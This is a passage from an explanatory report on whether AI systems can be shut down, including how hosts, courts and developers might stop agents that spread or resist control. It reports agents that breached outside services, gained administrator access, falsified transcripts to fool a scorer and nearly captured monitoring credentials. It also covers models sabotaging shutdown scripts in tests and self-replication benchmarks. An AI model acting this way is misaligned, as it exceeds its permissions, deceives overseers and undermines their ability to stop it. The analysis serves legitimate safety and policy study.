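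Once a system pays for its hosting from accounts it controls, its original operator can no longer stop it by closing an account. Each account must be in the name of a person or company, who may not know what the account is paying for. The obvious recipient of an order is then the host. Heim and colleagues argue that hosts should help enforce AI rules by verifying their customers' identities, restricting access and disabling uncontrollable systems. They consider this technically feasible because hosts already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Hosts could probably tell from those data how much computing a job uses and whether it is training a model or running one, but they could not reliably tell whether a person is still in charge of it. The scheme also needs many countries to join, since the work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

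A system that runs its own platform may have no hosting company for a court to order to shut it down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres, once someone has located the hardware, but says it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question the shutdown of a highly capable system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. A judge could in theory send an order to the owner of every machine, but most owners would not know they had a copy.

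METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has produced some of the best evidence on how close current systems are to this point. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

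This is fairly reassuring about the most extreme kind of platform control, but much less so about other kinds. METR had unusual access, including to the models' unedited reasoning, but each company could redact its own information or quietly withdraw, so the exercise was not an independent audit. The finding has also dated quickly, since METR, in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

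### Fifty hosts must all comply

If a system runs on many hosts, an order that nearly always works with one of them may still fail overall. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that 50 hosts must each shut down a copy, that each has a probability of 0.98 of complying, and that they act independently. The chance that all of them comply is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

Suppose a system runs on 50 hosts, and each independently has a 98% chance of complying with a shutdown order. In almost two cases out of three, at least one copy keeps running. On average only one host fails to comply, but one may be enough for the system to continue. For a 95% chance that all 50 comply, each host would have to be about 99.9% likely to comply.

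The result is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that hosts fail independently. If all 50 hosts used the same management software, and that software either worked everywhere or failed everywhere, the chance of complete success would be 98%. Repeating the order once would also raise the chance to about 98%, if each host that failed the first time had another 98% chance of complying.

But hosts that ignored the first order may well ignore the second. A large cloud company with a legal department will probably comply at once, while a small firm abroad may not. Repeating the order also takes time, and the system may be making new copies in the meantime.

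### A race between copying and removal

The birth–death process, a standard model from probability theory, describes such a race, though this too is only an illustration. Each running copy produces new copies at an average rate λ, and the authorities remove each copy at an average rate μ. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear.

The next thing to happen to a copy is either its removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or the creation of another copy, with probability λ/(λ + μ). If it makes another, there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore

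q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ. When copying is faster than removal, the correct solution is μ/λ. If there are n copies at the start, all n lines have to die out independently, so the probability of eventually removing everything is

(μ/λ)^n

If λ is twice μ, authorities are slower than the copying, but they still have a 50% chance of success if they start when there is only one copy. Their chance falls to 12.5% if they start when there are three copies and about 0.1% if there are ten. Somani and colleagues, who don't use this model, similarly warn that containment may be ineffective if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

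The result is also sensitive to the two rates. If copying is only 10% faster than removal, the chance that all copies eventually disappear, starting from ten, rises to about 39%. If removal is at least as fast as copying, all the copies will eventually disappear however many there were at the start, though it could take a long time.

The model assumes that the rates never change, that what happens to one copy does not affect the others, and that the hardware never runs out. Real authorities might do better than the model predicts, because removal should speed up once hosts know what to look for, and a large host could remove hundreds of copies at once. Authorities might also do worse, because the easiest copies to find would go first, leaving the harder ones.

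For large models, unlimited hardware is the least realistic of these assumptions. The most advanced models need specialised chips, which are concentrated in large data centres. A 2024 paper quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* calls this hardware "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that people can find it, deny it to particular users and count it. Each new copy of a large model needs spare chips and somebody to pay for them. This gives a host the chance to notice or refuse, which should keep λ low.

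Scarce hardware is less of an obstacle for small models that run on ordinary computers. Running one copy of a large model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A METR analysis from 2024, summarised on Longterm Wiki, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale. A shortage of hardware therefore seems likely to slow the copying of the largest models, but it doesn't guarantee that copies will be removed faster than they are made.

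### When the order could work but nobody dares

Now suppose the hospital's agent has locked nobody out and has no copies. The head of IT could stop it in a minute. But the agent also schedules operations and assigns beds, and nobody has done either by hand for two years, so she leaves it running.

The difference between this failure and the other is whether the system would stop if the people in charge accepted the consequences. At this hospital it would. The two are easy to confuse in a courtroom, because "we can't switch it off" may mean either that the controls don't work or that the wards would be in chaos without the system.

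Gruetzemacher also distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is impossible. One example of the first is "slow capture", in which organisations become more dependent on AI over several years while their staff lose the skills to work without it. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told AFP that growing dependence is a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own. For most organisations he is probably right, because they can become dependent on a system that does exactly what they ask.

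Dependence also makes the more drastic controls harder to use. Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become a worse kill switch as institutions automate more of their work, because it would also stop all the legitimate uses. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so an abrupt shutdown could have effects well beyond the system's operator.

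The US Defense Department's attempt to stop using Anthropic's model Claude shows how slow such a separation can be. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth set a six-month deadline. A memo of 6 March then gave senior leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units could request an exemption only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

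Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users were delaying the switch from Claude because they thought it was better than its rivals. The head of one contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the deadline allowed. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, said in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) that most suppliers would also find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

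The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, and a former defence official said this would have made it hard to remove quickly.

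Dependence may not explain the whole delay. Some users expected the dispute to be settled and saw little reason to hurry. The law was also uncertain until late in the process. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a Californian judge sided with Anthropic on 27 August in its challenge to wider federal restrictions, and that the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's own designation of the company as a security risk only on 25 September. Even so, this was a fairly easy case. The department's leaders wanted to stop, rival suppliers were available, and nobody has suggested that Claude obstructed its own removal, yet stopping still took seven months. A hospital with one system and no replacement would probably struggle to stop using it quickly.

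Officials are sometimes right to hesitate, since stopping the hospital's agent could injure more patients than the leak would. But if the agent is spreading, a week's delay may let one copy become ten and make the system impossible to stop. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown in time if they know beforehand that its side effects will be manageable.

### What contempt fines can still do

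A contempt fine makes disobedience more expensive than obedience. If the hospital group cannot stop its agent, no fine will make it obey, and jailing the director won't recover a password. Once the group produces evidence that it cannot comply, as *Rylander* requires, the judge has little reason to keep fining it.

The threat is more useful before anything goes wrong, because a company that expects a court to blame it for being unable to stop its agent has a reason to keep a working shutdown mechanism. Once the company has lost control, the judge can turn to someone who still has it, such as the cloud company hosting the agent. But a host does not break an injunction merely by having the defendant as a customer, so the patient may need a separate order against it. If the agent has spread to 50 hosts in different countries, she may need dozens of orders.

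When the group could stop the agent but is afraid to, a fine can in principle still work. If switching it off would cost the group $2 million a day in cancelled operations, a fine of $100,000 a day won't change its decision, but one of $3 million might. Few judges would impose the larger fine, because the group would either switch off the agent and disrupt the wards or pay with money meant for patient care. A judge would have the same concern when deciding whether to grant the injunction, since that decision has to take the public interest into account.

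The judge would more likely order the group to phase the agent out over several months and restrict its access to patients' records in the meantime. That may be best for the patients, but it gives the agent's supplier an incentive to make hospitals dependent on the product, because the more they depend on it, the less likely a judge is to order an immediate shutdown.

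## Have AI systems resisted or outrun attempts to stop them?

The hospital's agent is hypothetical, but in 2026 real agents worked for days or weeks before the people responsible for them noticed. In tests, models have disabled the script that was about to shut them down. There is still no well-documented case of a developer trying and failing to stop its own system.

### The attack on Hugging Face

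In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could break into software. The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents still shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for clues about how the test was scored. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and times are in UTC.

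| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal software store | On-call staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
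| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Had turned back to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03; staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Left accounts and files behind | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

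OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point, because it had started the test and controlled the machines the models ran on. On 27 June its staff looked into the agents' activity and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. The decision to continue was probably easier because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Staff had to distinguish an attack on the test's target from an attack on the company's own systems, and the people handling the July outage did not understand what the message board meant.

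Hugging Face could not control the agents and could only defend its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and told law enforcement, without knowing whose model was behind the attack. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because the logs looked like hacking, so the company ran a downloadable model on its own machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

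The agents got from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. A judge could hardly have held a hearing in that time. Many of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and nobody has explained why. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

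On 19 July OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to stop the first run. In that time the agents gained control of the research cluster. Some of them ran on a different model from the one that had led the Hugging Face attack, and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in storage. Stopping a run did not remove what its agents had left behind, so staff spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

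Most of what the public knows about this comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information, and their inquiry only ran to 13 July, before the cluster takeover. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but such records would still mislead an investigator who relied on them.

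Satter, Seetharaman and Cai (2026), in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated on or around 20 July, three days after the date OpenAI gave. Both accounts could be roughly right if Hugging Face did not count a routine question from a customer as first contact.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one.

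### The Australian government learns after 84 days

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was researching public medical spending, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on the Guardian and OpenAI's account, says the agent reached four government systems.

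OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government by emailing a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access and nearly four weeks after discovering it. Staff read the email the next day. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency that runs the portal reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service, on 15 September. The agency first asked OpenAI for details a week later.

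The government could have blocked the agent from its portal in June, but its systems detected nothing. OpenAI could have stopped the agent, but it did not notice either. By September there was probably nothing left to stop, so even a government shutdown power that worked perfectly would not have helped. A prompt warning in August would have let the agency start its own investigation weeks earlier. OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

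### Developers can pause their own work

OpenAI has since paused its own work on a much larger scale. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards, at what it calls significant cost. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it started that run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack.

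The 20 September run that staff were slow to end led to a broader pause. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press (AP) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. AP linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer, while OpenAI's own report attributed it to the September run.

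These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI still controlled its models, and they took effect without months of litigation. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume, even though it lost money every day it waited. It has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and hopes to eventually automate shutdown for the most severe problems.

### Models that disable a shutdown script

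The July agents mostly acted before anyone had tried to stop them. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown they knew was coming. It gave each model a series of simple maths problems on a test computer, then warned it that asking for another problem would shut the computer down. The model could alter the script that would carry out the shutdown.

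OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown. When explicitly told to allow it, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, and codex-mini, another OpenAI model, did so in 12. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), tested more models and wordings and found rates as high as 97%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own, which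 made sabotage much rarer in some models but did not eliminate it in all of them. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules.

Ambiguity probably explains much of the effect, and the drop from 79 to 7 is hard to explain if self-preservation alone drove o3's behavior. For a court, though, why a model resists shutdown matters less than whether it stops, and people will often give an agent a task first and an order to stop later without saying which takes priority. The experiments are weaker evidence about what models can do, because Palisade put the shutdown script where the model could change it. They measure how often a model will use an opportunity to avoid shutdown, and a better-placed switch might not offer one.

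The behaviour of 2026 models in the July incident fits the same explanation. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents kept going because they had not finished. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents volunteer for experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Some of those agents crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others, which an agent bent on its own survival would not do. But this was not a controlled shutdown experiment, so it gives no rate to compare with Palisade's. A group of agents that keeps working after individual members stop may also be harder to shut down than a single agent that resists shutdown.

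### Could a system copy itself out of reach?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-replication into separate skills in *RepliBench* (2025). To replicate, a system would have to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, install itself on a new machine, and keep running there.

The institute tested five models on 86 tasks, arranged in 20 groups. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself.

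Progress since then has been quick. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% for models from 2023 to about 60% for the best models two years later. It also said that an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests were simplified and covered each skill separately, while a real system would have to get through every stage. If there were four stages and a system had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, and a system that could retry failed stages would do better.

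Even the July agents, which reached several outside services, do not seem to have done this. OpenAI's list of key events includes the theft of credentials, source code and private data, but not the copying of model weights. The agents still needed OpenAI's machines to produce each new action, so ending the runs there stopped them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is much more worried about agents that remain inside the company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she predicted in late August that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI developer. She presents this as a personal view, but it is worth taking seriously because she had just read the agents' reasoning and because such an operation would not need to move any model weights.

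### Agents that write and run their developers' software

Developers are also deliberately giving agents more of this inside access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to estimate the 26%, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

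Neither number measures control over the platform. An engineer can reject code that Claude writes, and an agent that leads a research project may have no power to start or stop servers. But if agents write most of the software that manages those servers, the staff may understand it less well and be slower to notice a change.

### Agents on sealed hardware

Some people deliberately build agents that they cannot override. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed founders, developers and experts who work on "self-sovereign" agents. These agents hold cryptocurrency and social-media accounts and often run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The agent's program creates its passwords and digital keys inside the sealed area, so no person ever has them.

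The builders want to assure users that nobody is secretly steering the agent or can steal its money, which is a real benefit when strangers entrust funds to it. But the same arrangement is dangerous because language models make mistakes and nobody can take over the account to correct them. Hu, Liu and Rong identify this tension as the central difficulty.

Such agents can trade digital tokens, pay for services and post messages, but they are much less independent than "self-sovereign" suggests. A sealed chip hides the agent's data from the machine's owner, but the owner can still switch the machine off. Many of these agents also rely on a language model running on a company's servers, and that company can refuse to serve them. If the builders have arranged for the keys to be restored on another machine, the agent may restart there. A court could therefore make one host stop the agent and still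 be unable to recover its money.

### The furthest that a system has got

The July agents reached the second level of platform control set out earlier, in which a system holds administrator credentials in its operator's account. They had administrator access to OpenAI's internal software store for about nine days before the company took the store offline on 5 July. In the research cluster, staff began to stop them within hours. An agent created an administrator account there at 16:48 on 19 July, and staff deleted it at 00:55 the next morning.

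The agents came close to the next level, control of the monitoring. On 19 July they obtained credentials for the tool that monitors OpenAI's network, but the tool had raised the alarm more than two and a half hours earlier. If they had obtained the credentials before the alarm, OpenAI might have had to rely on an outsider to notice what was happening.

Some AI agents pay for their own hosting, but only because people set them up to do so, and their hosts can still disconnect them. Nobody has publicly documented a capable system running on machines where no host could revoke its access.

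## What have courts and police done about software that nobody could switch off?

Courts and police have already dealt with software that no owner could stop, although it was far simpler than an AI model. Some of it ran on blockchains, which are shared records kept by thousands of computers, and some ran on computers that criminals had hijacked. The authorities had little success acting against the software itself, but did better when they went after the companies and machines it depended on.

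### Tornado Cash

The Ethereum blockchain records every payment publicly, so anyone can follow money from one address to the next. Tornado Cash hides the link between addresses by letting users pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. To withdraw, they supply a cryptographic proof that they are owed the money, which doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. Some people use it for privacy and others to launder stolen funds.

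Each pool is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. Every computer in the Ethereum network keeps a copy and runs it when a user sends a request and pays a fee. Some smart contracts have an administrator who can change them. The people behind Tornado Cash irrevocably gave up that control, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains. This made the contracts immutable, so nobody can alter them, delete them or block a user.

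"Immutable" is a slight overstatement, because the people running Ethereum can change its record if enough of them agree. In 2016 most of them adopted new software to reverse a large theft. But a judge could hardly get that result by ordering one company to act.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, alleging that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. That included $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers linked to the North Korean government. The Treasury listed the contracts' addresses as well as the organisation, which made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts.

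The same day, Tornado Cash's website went offline, and the code-sharing service GitHub removed its code and suspended the developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital token worth one dollar, also froze about $75,000 of its tokens held at Tornado Cash addresses. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that deposits fell by 68% over the next 30 days. The sanctions therefore deterred people who feared prosecution, but anyone else could still use the contracts.

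Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. According to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, the court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. The court concluded that these contracts weren't property because nobody could keep anyone out of them.

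The Treasury's regulations counted contracts and services as property, but the judges held that the programs were neither. They reasoned that a contract requires two parties to agree, and here one side was only code, while a service requires human effort. The trial judge had compared the programs to a vending machine, which also handles transactions automatically. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals court distinguished the programs from vending machines because vending machines have owners.

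The ruling awkwardly leaves software open to sanctions if its developers can still change it, so they may put it out of the Treasury's reach by giving up that power. The judges recognised the danger of money laundering but said that Congress would have to update the 1970s statute. Levin and colleagues point out that the reasoning may not protect contracts that somebody can still modify, and that the court never decided whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation.

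Even a victory for the Treasury would not have stopped the programs. The court noted that "the immutable smart contracts continue operating" regardless of what was on the sanctions list.

The Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, notified the trial court (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025), and argued that this ended the case. The users wanted a judgment so that the Treasury could not restore the sanctions, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In April the trial judge issued a judgment that set aside the sanctions and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

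### Punishing the developers

Prosecutors had more success against people. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an electronic tag to prepare his case.

In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the sanctions charge rests on the claim that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022. Since he could not operate the immutable contracts, the charge has to concern the parts around them that people still ran, such as the website.

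Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him. At a hearing in April 2026, described in Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, his lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary users does not make a developer an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. Prosecutors said he had helped the launderers and profited from them. Failla did not rule that day. Storm was still contesting his one conviction, and prosecutors had asked for an October retrial on the two charges without a verdict.

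The third developer, Roman Semenov, also faces American charges. He stayed on the sanctions list when the software came off it, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

Prison may well deter other programmers from building software like Tornado Cash, but it could not stop Tornado Cash itself, because the developers no longer had any control that a judge could order them to use. The contracts would have kept running even if all three men had been in custody and willing to help.

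Tornado Cash's smart contracts were still running in October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The thieves had reportedly received funds through Tornado Cash beforehand.

The Binance theft also shows the difference an off switch makes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues another dollar token, froze $971 million of the stolen money 37 minutes after the main theft. Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Qazinform's *New clues emerge in $6.3 billion Binance hack investigation* says they exchanged about 325 million of Tether's tokens for ether, which suggests they had foreseen the risk of a freeze. These figures come from the analysis firm TRM Labs, which blames a North Korean group, though no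 government has confirmed this.

### Suing an organisation with no officers

Ooki DAO was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) whose members voted with digital tokens on how to run its software. The software let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*, a company called bZeroX ran the software from 2019 to 2021, then the founders transferred control to the token holders.

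The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, sued the DAO in September 2022. The DAO had no office, officers or registered agent to receive the legal papers, so the commission submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and announced them in the members' online forum. After cryptocurrency groups objected, Judge William Orrick told the commission to serve at least one identifiable token holder as well, and it served the two founders.

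Nobody appeared for the DAO, so Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting" because it treated a DAO as a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. It is a rather weak precedent, since no member of the DAO was in court to argue otherwise. But it shows that an organization without officers can still be sued.

Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading bans, but Global Relay doubted that the regulator could easily collect the money from members who were often anonymous. The founders and bZeroX, by contrast, had known names and addresses, and they had already agreed to pay $250,000 in a separate settlement.

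The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports that Orrick also ordered anyone in the United States who supplied the DAO with web hosting or domain names to take its website down. This was the most practical part of the judgment, because such companies can do so in minutes. Without the website, users could still send requests directly to the programs on Ethereum, although few ordinary customers would know how.

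Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, Ooki's software was controlled by its token holders, who could change it by voting. A court could in theory order them to vote to shut it down. But it would first have to find enough of them, and those who stayed anonymous would have little reason to fear being held in contempt.

### Taking a botnet away from its operators

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The computers' owners usually don't know about the infection, and the criminals are often in countries that will not arrest them. American police and prosecutors have developed a method for such cases that doesn't need the defendant's cooperation.

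The GameOver Zeus botnet stole banking passwords and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2014 the FBI estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. It had no central server for the authorities to seize, because each infected computer kept a list of others and passed instructions to them. If that failed, the computer used a formula to generate 1,000 new domain names a week and tried them until it found one that worked. The authorities had to block all of these names, because the criminals could regain control by registering just one.

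On 28 May 2014 a federal court in Pittsburgh issued a temporary restraining order against the Russian whom prosecutors accused of running the network, Evgeniy Bogachev, and several people known only by nicknames. Nobody expected them to obey. The useful parts of the court's orders concerned other parties:

- American domain registries, the companies that keep the master list for endings such as .com and .org, had to redirect the generated names to a server under the government's control.
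- The formula also produced Russian .ru names, and the court could not command the Russian registry. American internet providers therefore had to block their customers' connections to those names.
- Investigators could record the internet addresses of infected computers that contacted the government's server, so that internet providers could warn the owners.

Meanwhile, technicians altered the lists that infected computers exchanged, so that the computers contacted the new server instead of one another. By 11 July the Justice Department could report that it had cut off nearly all the active infected computers from the criminals. But the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%, because the orders did not allow the government to remove anything from people's machines and the owners had to do it themselves.

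The day before that report, security researchers announced that they had found a new version of the malware. It no longer used the peer-to-peer network and used a different formula to generate domain names, so the old list of names was useless against it. The new network was much smaller, but the criminals had needed only about six weeks to start again. Bogachev was never arrested, despite a reward of $3 million.

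A 2016 change to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also made it easier for American investigators to clean up infected computers. One judge can now authorise remote searches of hijacked computers in five or more federal districts. Previously, the FBI might have needed a warrant from a judge in each district.

The FBI used such warrants against PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government had installed on Windows computers, according to the Justice Department. The hackers had lost control of one of their servers' internet addresses. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7, and infected computers worldwide began contacting Sekoia for instructions. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia worked out how to send it, and the FBI confirmed in tests that it did not damage anything else.

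Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the FBI used nine warrants to delete the PlugX malware from 4,258 American computers. About 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the malware's server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses, so the FBI may have reached a much larger share of infected computers than these numbers suggest. This version of PlugX also spreads through USB sticks, so an uncleaned stick could reinfect a computer. American warrants do not cover computers abroad.

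Some hackers, unlike those behind PlugX, have fought back. In September 2024 the FBI took over a Chinese-run botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the operators tried to move the devices to new servers and flooded the FBI's own systems with traffic. He said they abandoned the network when they realised who they were up against.

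These operations succeeded because the authorities could act without the person responsible, using a few registries, a single server address or a warrant for the infected machines. They also needed months to prepare, and they had that time because the malware was doing roughly the same thing every day.

### English orders against "persons unknown"

English courts can issue an injunction without knowing who it will bind. The claimant describes the defendants by what they have done, for example as "the persons who demanded bitcoin on 10 October", and the judge decides how to notify them, perhaps by email.

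In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers had locked the computer systems of a Canadian insurance company. The company's insurer in England paid them a ransom of about $950,000 in bitcoin, and investigators traced 96 of the bitcoins to an account at the Bitfinex exchange. The High Court treated bitcoin as property and froze those coins. It also ordered Bitfinex to disclose what it knew about the account holder. Although the hackers could ignore the order, Bitfinex could block the account and had reason to comply because it had a business to protect.

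The coins would have been much harder to freeze if the hackers had kept them in a wallet of their own. In a later English case, *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, a company that claimed to have lost the keys to its bitcoin asked the court to make the network's developers write software to return the coins. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that the argument was serious enough for a trial. The company later dropped the case, so it is still unclear whether English law would require developers to do this.

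The Supreme Court went further in *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers* (2023). Thirty-eight councils had obtained injunctions against unauthorised camps that bound anyone who might arrive in future. The court held that judges have the power to bind such "newcomers". Because newcomers have had no chance to defend themselves, the court set strict conditions. The claimant must show a compelling need that other remedies do not meet, disclose the arguments against its own case and advertise the order widely. The order should cover a limited area and normally end within a year unless the court renews it, and anyone affected can ask the court to change or cancel it.

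This kind of order could help against an AI system that moves between hosts. In the hospital example, the patient might need dozens of separate American orders if the agent spread to 50 hosts. An English judge might instead issue one order against "persons unknown who host the agent", which would bind a new host once it knew about the order. No English court appears to have done this for AI, and it is uncertain whether one would, because the judgment concerned trespass on land. A host in another country could also ignore the order unless a local court enforced it.

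### Would the same methods work against AI?

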